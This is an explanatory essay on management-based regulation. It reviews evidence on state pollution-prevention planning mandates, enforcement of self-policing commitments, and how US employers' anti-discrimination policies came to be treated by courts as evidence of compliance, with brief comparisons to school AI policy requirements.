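Firms in a planning programme may have started improving before it began. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary planning programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up with the metal finishing industry in 1998. More than 300 firms joined and showed reductions in their environmental impact since 1992. The law professor Jason Scott Johnston found that many of these improvements came before the programme started, and concluded that its own effect was limited at best.

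Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, avoided this mistake by comparing plants in the 14 states that adopted planning laws in the 1990s with plants in states that did not. She used repeated reports from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Her method resembles the one researchers used to study anti-bullying laws, except that it follows individual plants. The following invented example shows the calculation.

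| Average plant | Releases before the law | Releases after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a state with a planning law | 200,000 pounds | 120,000 pounds | −80,000 pounds |
| In a state without one | 180,000 pounds | 160,000 pounds | −20,000 pounds |

Under this method, the law accounts for only 60,000 pounds of the 80,000-pound drop, because releases also fell by 20,000 pounds where there was no law. Following the same plants also prevents a state's average from falling merely because its dirtiest factories closed.

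Bennear examined the total pounds of toxic chemicals each plant released, whether it took steps to reduce pollution at the source, and how many chemicals it reported. She found that releases fell further at plants under a planning mandate and that these plants were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at the source. In a companion study, which Coglianese and Nash summarise, she estimated that releases at these plants fell by nearly 60,000 pounds more than at similar plants elsewhere.

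The effect Bennear found is large. In a later study with a different sample, the average plant released about 197,000 pounds a year. If Bennear's figure is also annual, it is about 30% of that.

The evidence on source reduction makes the result more convincing because it shows how planning could have lowered releases. It is weaker evidence by itself, since a plant can report a project that achieves little, and *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* notes documented cases of "greenwashing" as well as real successes.

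### Could the plants have changed only their reports?

Bennear counted the chemicals each plant reported because a plant can lower its reported pollution without polluting much less. Plants have to report a chemical only if they use more than a threshold amount. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year, and a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a chemical and releases 4,000. It then cuts its use to 9,900 pounds and its releases to 3,800. Its releases have fallen by only 200 pounds, but the public record shows a fall from 4,000 to nothing.

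This seems to have happened on a large scale in Massachusetts. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller 2004), a progress report on the research project that produced Bennear's study, describes a separate analysis of the state's reporting thresholds, which found that up to 40% of the decline in the state's reported releases may have come from chemicals dropping below the threshold. People using the reports to sort plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest could put a plant in the wrong group 45% of the time.

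The federal threshold applies in every state, so it distorts Bennear's comparison only if plants with a mandate were more likely to fall below it. That is quite plausible, because the Massachusetts law encourages companies to cut their use of toxic chemicals, and a company that gets below the state threshold for a chemical also avoids the planning requirement and the fee for it. But even if 40% of the extra reduction had come from plants crossing the federal threshold, about 36,000 of the 60,000 pounds would remain.

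Plants also report their own releases, and many estimate them. A consistent error does little harm to the comparison because it appears both before and after the law, but a planning law could change the errors. A company that traces its solvent through the factory for the first time may find it has been overstating its releases, and correcting the figure will look like a reduction. It may also find leaks it had never counted, which would make the law look less effective than it was.

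A harder problem is that a change in public opinion could have both produced the law and pushed companies to clean up, and comparing states can't separate the law's effect from that of public opinion. In Massachusetts, campaigners had come close to winning bans on many toxic chemicals. Managers there had good reason to use less of these chemicals even without a planning requirement, because the legislature could reconsider a ban.

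Total pounds released are also an imperfect measure of harm. A plant that replaces 10,000 pounds of a mild irritant with 1,000 pounds of a potent carcinogen has cut its releases by 90% but may have made its neighbours less safe. Bennear's results therefore show that planning mandates probably reduced the quantity of pollution, but not how many people avoided illness.

### A later study of state programmes

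Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied state pollution prevention programmes more broadly. The programmes offered technical help, seminars, grants and awards, and many states also charged filing fees or penalised companies that failed to report. The study tests whether states could reduce toxic releases without ordering anyone to pollute less, but it doesn't isolate planning mandates, so it doesn't directly test Bennear's result.

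A study of 6,486 manufacturing plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003 found that a state programme reduced the average plant's releases by 11 to 15%. The reduction was larger when the study excluded chemicals that the Clean Air Act already regulated, which made up about half of all releases by weight, so the Act probably wasn't the cause.

Bui and Kapon also tested whether plants in the states with programmes had already been cutting releases faster than others. They assigned each state a false start date at least a year before the real one and looked for an effect from that date. If the plants had already been cutting releases faster, the false date would have shown an effect, but they found none.

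The study's main weakness is that it has little data from before the programmes began. The release data begin in 1988, and 61% of the plants were in states that had started a programme by 1989, which left 8,240 yearly plant reports from before a programme began and 89,261 from afterwards. The estimated reduction was largest, at 23 to 28%, in the states that acted before 1990, but average total releases there were almost the same before and after adoption. The reduction appears only after statistical adjustment, and it depends on a short period of early data. The study also included only plants that reported every year, which excluded about two-thirds of the available records, including those of plants that closed.

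Bui and Kapon found no significant direct effect in states that started after 1990. They attribute this to information having already reached those states. Releases fell at plants in industries where many factories elsewhere had access to a state programme with advice or training, and this spillover was nearly twice as strong in the late-adopting states. A method for replacing a degreasing solvent in New Jersey works just as well in Nebraska and can spread there through trade networks.

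If planning mandates spread knowledge in the same way, Bennear's comparison understates their effect. Suppose planning cuts releases by 60,000 pounds at plants required to plan, and by 15,000 pounds at plants in other states whose managers hear about the results. The comparison would show a difference of only 45,000 pounds.

Technical assistance had the clearest effect of any single type of programme, lowering releases of chemicals not covered by the Clean Air Act by about 20%. Massachusetts combines its planning mandate with this kind of help, so some of the benefit that Bennear attributes to planning laws may have come from advisers who visited factories. However, 48 states had some sort of pollution prevention programme by May 1991, so many of the plants without a planning mandate could get help too.

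Filing fees were associated with a rise of almost 22% in reported releases, and penalties for not reporting were associated with a fall of about 23%. A small fee seems unlikely to make a factory pollute more. It is more likely that these rules changed what companies wrote on the forms, which is another reason for caution about any study that relies on self-reported figures.

Some states also set targets for cutting toxic releases or hazardous waste, usually by 30% to 80%, with no penalty for missing them. Because these targets apply to the state as a whole, they give individual plants little reason to act. For chemicals not covered by the Clean Air Act, Bui and Kapon found no significant further reduction after the target date.

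### Why planning could work here

Reducing pollution can save factories money, because toxic waste often consists of materials the company has paid for and failed to use. Coglianese and Lazer expect a duty to plan to be enough in such cases, but most organisations that have to write a policy lack this financial incentive.

Many of the experts at a conference that Coglianese and Nash describe doubted that planning alone would bring about the biggest environmental improvements, which they thought need large capital investments or a different business strategy. If a new filter would cost $5 million and save the company nothing, the company probably won't install it, even if its plan identifies it. Small companies and those with thin profit margins may lack the staff or money to act even on a good plan.

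The time spent on planning also counts against its benefits. One participant estimated that the paperwork for a federal rule on chemical accident planning took companies nearly 100,000 hours of management time a year and cost tens of millions of dollars.

Published release figures probably helped as well. Coglianese and Nash write that some managers were shocked when the first figures showed their companies at or near the top of EPA's list of polluters, and began setting goals and monitoring progress. Plants in every state had to publish these figures, so publication alone can't explain why releases fell faster under planning laws. But it may have made the plans more effective, because a manager who knows that next year's figure will be public has a reason to choose from the options listed in the plan.

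These conditions are less common than they might seem. Stavins and Miller describe a model that supports the usual argument for planning rules, which is strongest when the risk is hard to measure. Toxic releases are only partly hard to measure, because someone can at least count the pounds. The best evidence for planning mandates therefore comes from a problem that was easier to measure than many of the problems lawmakers use them to address. School districts, for example, publish no yearly count of confidential records that staff have pasted into chatbots.

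### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

If carrying out a plan doesn't save money, the company needs another reason to do it. Enforcement can provide one, even when the programme itself is about management. In the 1990s and early 2000s, EPA led a campaign to clean up the Charles River in Boston by setting goals for the whole river and focusing managers' attention on water quality. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson, whose study Coglianese and Nash summarise, argued that the inspections and enforcement actions resulting from those goals were a major reason the water improved.

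In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested the role of enforcement more systematically by studying US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. EPA's Audit Policy reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel treated a facility's use of the policy as a commitment to police itself, and examined which facilities later improved their compliance.

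Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

Unlike close surveillance, explicit threats did not help, because a company that promises to audit itself to avoid an imminent penalty gets what it wants as soon as it makes the promise. A company that volunteers probably has at least one manager who wants to find violations, and regular inspections help that manager justify the budget. Close surveillance of competitors also helps, because a company that spends money on compliance loses less ground if its rivals have to do the same.

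These findings don't fully establish what caused the pattern. Companies that come forward without a threat might have improved anyway. Inspectors also choose which facilities to visit, often for reasons related to the facilities' past conduct.

The result still casts some doubt on mandatory policies, since every organisation under a mandate commits because the law requires it. The companies with the worst records were also the least likely to keep their promises, and they are the ones a legislature most wants to change. Bennear's study suggests that mandatory planning can still work, at least where it can uncover savings. Richard Andrews and colleagues found some support for this view in a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities. Plants whose customers had required them to adopt an environmental management system reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills than plants with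 no such system, though there was no significant difference in other areas.

Regulators have sometimes rewarded good management with fewer inspections. EPA's National Environmental Performance Track, which began in 2000, exempted its members from routine agency inspections. To join, a facility needed a good environmental record and an independently verified management system. Such exemptions free inspectors to visit worse polluters, but Short and Toffel's findings suggest that they could also remove some of the pressure on well-run companies to keep their commitments.

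## Anti-discrimination policies in US workplaces

Much as EPA rewarded well-managed facilities with fewer inspections, American courts have rewarded employers for having anti-discrimination policies, often without checking whether the policies worked. Lauren Edelman, the sociologist who developed the idea of symbolic compliance, studied how this came about.

### A ban that didn't explain how to comply

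The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It did not clearly define discrimination, according to *Organizations and Law* from the podcast Talking About Organizations, and it did not require employers to have a policy. Many employers wrote one anyway. They also opened equal opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures for formal complaints by employees.

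The act therefore imposes an ambiguous duty but doesn't require employers to write a policy. An employee who loses a promotion because of her race can sue even if her employer has an excellent policy. Ohio's law on school AI policies, by contrast, doesn't ban any particular harm.

This history is still relevant to AI safety policy mandates, because employers had to decide what compliance would look like, and judges then had to decide how much those choices counted as evidence of compliance. If a mandate doesn't specify the policy's contents, judges don't have to make that second decision, since an organisation complies simply by having the document.

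### How a policy becomes proof

A hypothetical bank illustrates Edelman's argument. As of 1966, it has never promoted a Black clerk to manager. Its directors know they must not discriminate, but they don't know how a court would decide whether they had. Changing who gets promoted would upset the existing managers and take years to show results. A written policy and a grievance procedure are quick to adopt and easy for outsiders to see, so the bank adopts both.

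The bank's personnel manager describes them at a professional conference, and other banks copy them. Twenty years later, nearly every bank has a grievance procedure, and a bank without one looks careless. When a clerk sues over a lost promotion, the judge can't observe what the manager was thinking, but can see that the bank has everything a responsible employer is supposed to have. The judge takes this as a sign that the bank treated the clerk fairly.

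Edelman calls this last step legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law now comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to control.

Edelman tested the earlier steps by studying when employers adopted these measures. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990) traced personnel practices in 52 organisations and found that the civil rights laws of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate. Employers responded by giving workers more formal protections.

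Lauren Edelman's 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, used a nationwide survey of 346 organisations to model how anti-discrimination rules and offices appeared and became standard. It argued that employers had so much freedom in how they complied because the law was ambiguous, regulated procedures more than results, and was weakly enforced. Employers first responded by creating visible symbols of compliance.

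In a study of 279 organisations, Frank Dobbin and John Sutton found that new laws led employers to create departments for personnel, anti-discrimination, safety and benefits. Middle managers later stopped connecting these departments with the law and justified them in purely economic terms.

These studies support Edelman's account of how the policies spread. But they measure only what employers adopted, so without data on how employers treated people, they can't show that the policies had no effect.

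### What judges did with employers' policies

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, studied judges' deference to employers' policies in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students coded how each judge treated 45 kinds of policies, offices and procedures. The researchers counted a judge as deferring to a policy if the judge used it as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether the policy was adequate or despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

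Judges deferred more often over time. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff lacked clout and when they had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motives.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reports that district judges deferred to at least one policy or procedure in 20 to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

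One example is a 1984 case about a hospital that dismissed a Black employee in what it called a reduction in force, although he was the only person to lose his job. The personnel director had told him that filing a grievance would be "useless". The appeals court nonetheless counted it against him that he had not filed one, and overturned a finding of race discrimination.

Krieger and colleagues also found that a plaintiff's odds of at least a partial victory fell by about two-thirds for each policy or procedure the judge deferred to. One such deference would lower a plaintiff's chance from 43%, the sample average, to about 20%. Judges deferred to a policy nearly twice as often as they scrutinized one and found it adequate, and deference hurt plaintiffs almost as much.

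Krieger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the whole pattern comes from judges who decide for the employer first and mention the policy afterwards. First, deference made the most difference in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favour plaintiffs. On the study's estimates, it cut a plaintiff's odds of winning by about 80% before a clearly liberal judge and by about half before a clearly conservative one. Second, the link between deference and employer wins also held when employers had asked for judgment without a trial, a stage at which judges are not allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favour.

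These reasons are helpful but not decisive. A judge who thinks a claim is weak may not bother to examine the employer's policy closely, and the claim would probably have failed anyway. Krieger and colleagues accept that they can't establish the direction of causation, but argue that this matters less than it seems, because employers who read such opinions will conclude that an ineffective policy can protect them.

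### The 1998 harassment rulings

The Supreme Court gave policies a formal role in two cases on sexual harassment by supervisors, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. An employer is normally liable for such harassment. But if the supervisor did not fire, demote or similarly penalise the employee, the employer can defend itself by proving that:

- it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly
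- the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure or to avoid the harm in some other way

This gives every employer a strong reason to have a policy and a complaint procedure. By 1998, 95% of companies already had grievance procedures for sexual harassment and 74% had training, according to *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019). The Court therefore endorsed practices that employers had developed themselves, much as Edelman's theory would predict.

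Officially, having a policy is not enough to establish the defence. Boca Raton had a harassment policy but lost because it never distributed the policy to its lifeguards, and the policy did not assure employees that they could bypass a harassing supervisor when they complained.

Lower courts have sometimes been less demanding. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee had to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused. The policy did not promise to protect her from retaliation, and she testified that she and several colleagues were afraid to complain. The federal district court in New York acknowledged the procedure's flaws but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

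The 1998 rulings can't explain most of the deference that Edelman and colleagues found, because their sample ended in 1999. Judges were also less likely to defer in harassment cases, where the Supreme Court had made policies relevant, than in cases about an employer's motives.

### Which measures changed who became a manager

If employers' measures were purely symbolic, adopting them should not change who gets promoted. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, tested this at 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They combined employers' yearly reports to the government on their workers' race and sex with a survey of when each workplace adopted seven common measures. They compared each workplace before and after adoption, adjusting for changes such as growth, lawsuits and the local labour market.

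The table shows each group's average share of managers when employers adopted a measure, and its estimated share with the measure in place.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee or task force | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% → 14.2% | No clear change | 2.4% → 2.5% |
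| Mentoring programme | No clear change | 1.7% → 2.1% | No clear change |
| Networking programme | 19.3% → 20.6% | No clear change | 2.0% → 1.8% |
| Rating managers on diversity | 16.0% → 16.8% | No clear change | 2.4% → 2.2% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | 1.7% → 1.6% | No clear change |

Committees, full-time staff and affirmative action plans all make a particular person or group responsible for progress. They had the broadest benefits, and none had a clear negative effect on white women, Black women or Black men. Training had no clear benefit for any of these groups, and the share of Black women fell slightly after employers introduced it. Training worked better, at least for white women, where the employer had also made someone responsible for diversity.

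Kalev and colleagues argue that a goal gets lost among production quotas and budgets when no one in particular is responsible for it. A committee that meets regularly can notice that a department never promotes women and ask why. An annual training session may change what managers know without giving anyone the job of checking what they do.

Employers had mostly chosen diversity training, the less effective option. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces had it, while 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff. Training may appeal to employers partly because it visibly shows effort without giving anyone power over promotions.

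Even the best measures had modest effects. In a workplace with 90 managers, a committee would add about three white women as managers, and about one Black woman across three such workplaces. The data also group everyone above first-line supervisor together, so they don't show whether anyone reached top management.

A new chief executive who cares about diversity might both set up a committee and promote more women, which would make the committee look effective even if it had no effect. Kalev and colleagues tested for changes in the two or three years before adoption, and repeated the analysis using only employers that eventually adopted each measure. The results were similar. These checks make that explanation less likely, but they can't rule out a change of leadership in the same year as adoption.

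The closest equivalent to these measures in school AI policy is Maryland's requirement that every school system name an AI coordinator. The comparison is loose, because keeping student records out of chatbots is a different task from making promotions fair. But a legislature that can impose only one requirement has some reason to make schools put someone in charge rather than hold a training course.

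### Plans that the government required

Affirmative action plans were the only one of the seven measures that the government required some employers to adopt. From 1971, federal contractors had to write a plan that assessed their workforce every year, set goals for hiring women and minorities, and gave a timetable for reaching them. They also had to put a staff member in charge, with enough authority and resources to carry out the plan. This was management-based regulation that set minimum contents for the plan. The requirement lasted until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

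In Kalev and colleagues' sample, 7% of contractors never had the plan the rule required, while 20% of firms that had never held a contract wrote one anyway.

Becoming a contractor did not by itself increase the share of managers who were women or Black. Some employers may have improved their figures before bidding for government work, which would hide part of the effect. But after a federal compliance review, which about a third of contractors faced, the odds that a manager was a white woman or a Black man each rose by about 8%. Discrimination lawsuits increased the odds by 15% for white women and by 3 to 5% for Black women and Black men. This fits Short and Toffel's finding that companies are more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watch them closely.

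Diversity training also worked better under federal oversight. After training began, the representation of white women and Black men in management rose at government contractors, while that of white and Black women fell at workplaces without government contracts. Kalev and colleagues suggest this was because contractors had usually put someone in charge of compliance.

Kalev and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Jonathan Leonard of 3,091 contractors with plans. Employers that set higher hiring goals made more progress, although the goals were far too optimistic and almost no employer reached them. An ambitious written goal can therefore be useful even if the organisation misses it.

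### Harassment training and grievance procedures

As with bullying laws, surveys can't easily show whether anti-harassment programmes work, because the programmes may also increase reporting. Dobbin and Kalev instead looked at the share of women in management at 805 private employers from 1971 to 2002. Harassment often drives women out of their jobs, so a programme that reduces it should increase that share.

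The result depended on the programme:

- **Training for managers** raised the shares of white, Black and Asian-American women in management. It teaches managers to recognise harassment and intervene.
- **Training for all employees** brought no gains, and the share of white women fell. It mostly explains the law and lists forbidden behaviour.
- **Grievance procedures** brought no overall gain for any group, and the share of Asian-American women fell.

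The effects varied widely between workplaces. Where women held less than about 7% of management jobs, the shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women in management all fell after employers created grievance procedures. In these workplaces, manager training was followed by a 16% increase in white women managers. Training helped the three minority groups only where women already held more than 37.5% of management jobs, with increases of 14 to 16%.

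The failure of grievance procedures is a particular problem for the courts because the 1998 defence depends on them. Dobbin and Kalev cite a survey of federal workers in which 66% of those who complained faced retaliation. In other surveys, complaints rarely led an employer to move or dismiss the harasser. Women who complained also fared worse in their careers and health than women who kept quiet. An employee may therefore have good reasons not to complain, but a court can still treat her silence as unreasonable.

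Manager training did not make grievance procedures work better. Dobbin and Kalev suggest alternatives such as an independent ombudsperson, who can hear a complaint in confidence and explain the employee's options without starting a formal case.

The indirect test is limited because an employer might create a grievance procedure after a scandal that was already driving women away, and because the number of women managers depends on many things besides harassment. But older surveys of federal workers also show no sign that the programmes reduced harassment. In 1980, when training and complaint procedures were almost unknown, 42% of women reported harassment in the previous two years. By 1987, three-quarters of federal workers had completed training, but the figure was still 42%, and in 1994 it was 44%.

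The success of harassment training for managers doesn't necessarily contradict the poor results for diversity training. Harassment training gave managers something specific to do when they saw a problem, so it gave them a kind of responsibility as well as information.

### How a symbolic policy can gain force

The main reply to Edelman's theory is that a policy adopted for show may later have real effects. An employer may open an equal opportunity office only to impress a court, but it then has to hire somebody to run the office. That person may believe in the work and will usually want to produce results.

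Edelman's own research with Stephen Petterson offers some support. According to Kalev and colleagues' summary, equal opportunity departments expanded efforts to recruit women and minorities, and those efforts made workplaces more diverse, but the departments had no direct effect on diversity. Researchers who looked only for a direct effect would have dismissed the departments as symbolic.

Outsiders can also use a policy against the organisation that wrote it. In a 1986 case that Krieger and colleagues describe, Mississippi Power & Light defended its refusal to promote a woman by citing a rule against employing relatives, since her husband worked there. The court found that promoting her would not have broken the rule. The company had also ignored the rule for many men whose wives worked there. She won, partly because the court could compare the company's conduct with its written rule.

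In the sample, plaintiffs were far more likely to win when a judge examined a policy and found it inadequate. A written policy can therefore help an employee as well as an employer, if the judge examines what it says and how the employer applied it.

There is less evidence that policies improve simply with age. Kalev and colleagues found that the measures worked no better in one period than another, or for employers that adopted them early. Grievance procedures had been common for years by the end of Dobbin and Kalev's study, but they still did not produce an overall gain. They depend on employees who are often afraid to use them, whereas an equal opportunity office has staff who can start a recruitment drive.
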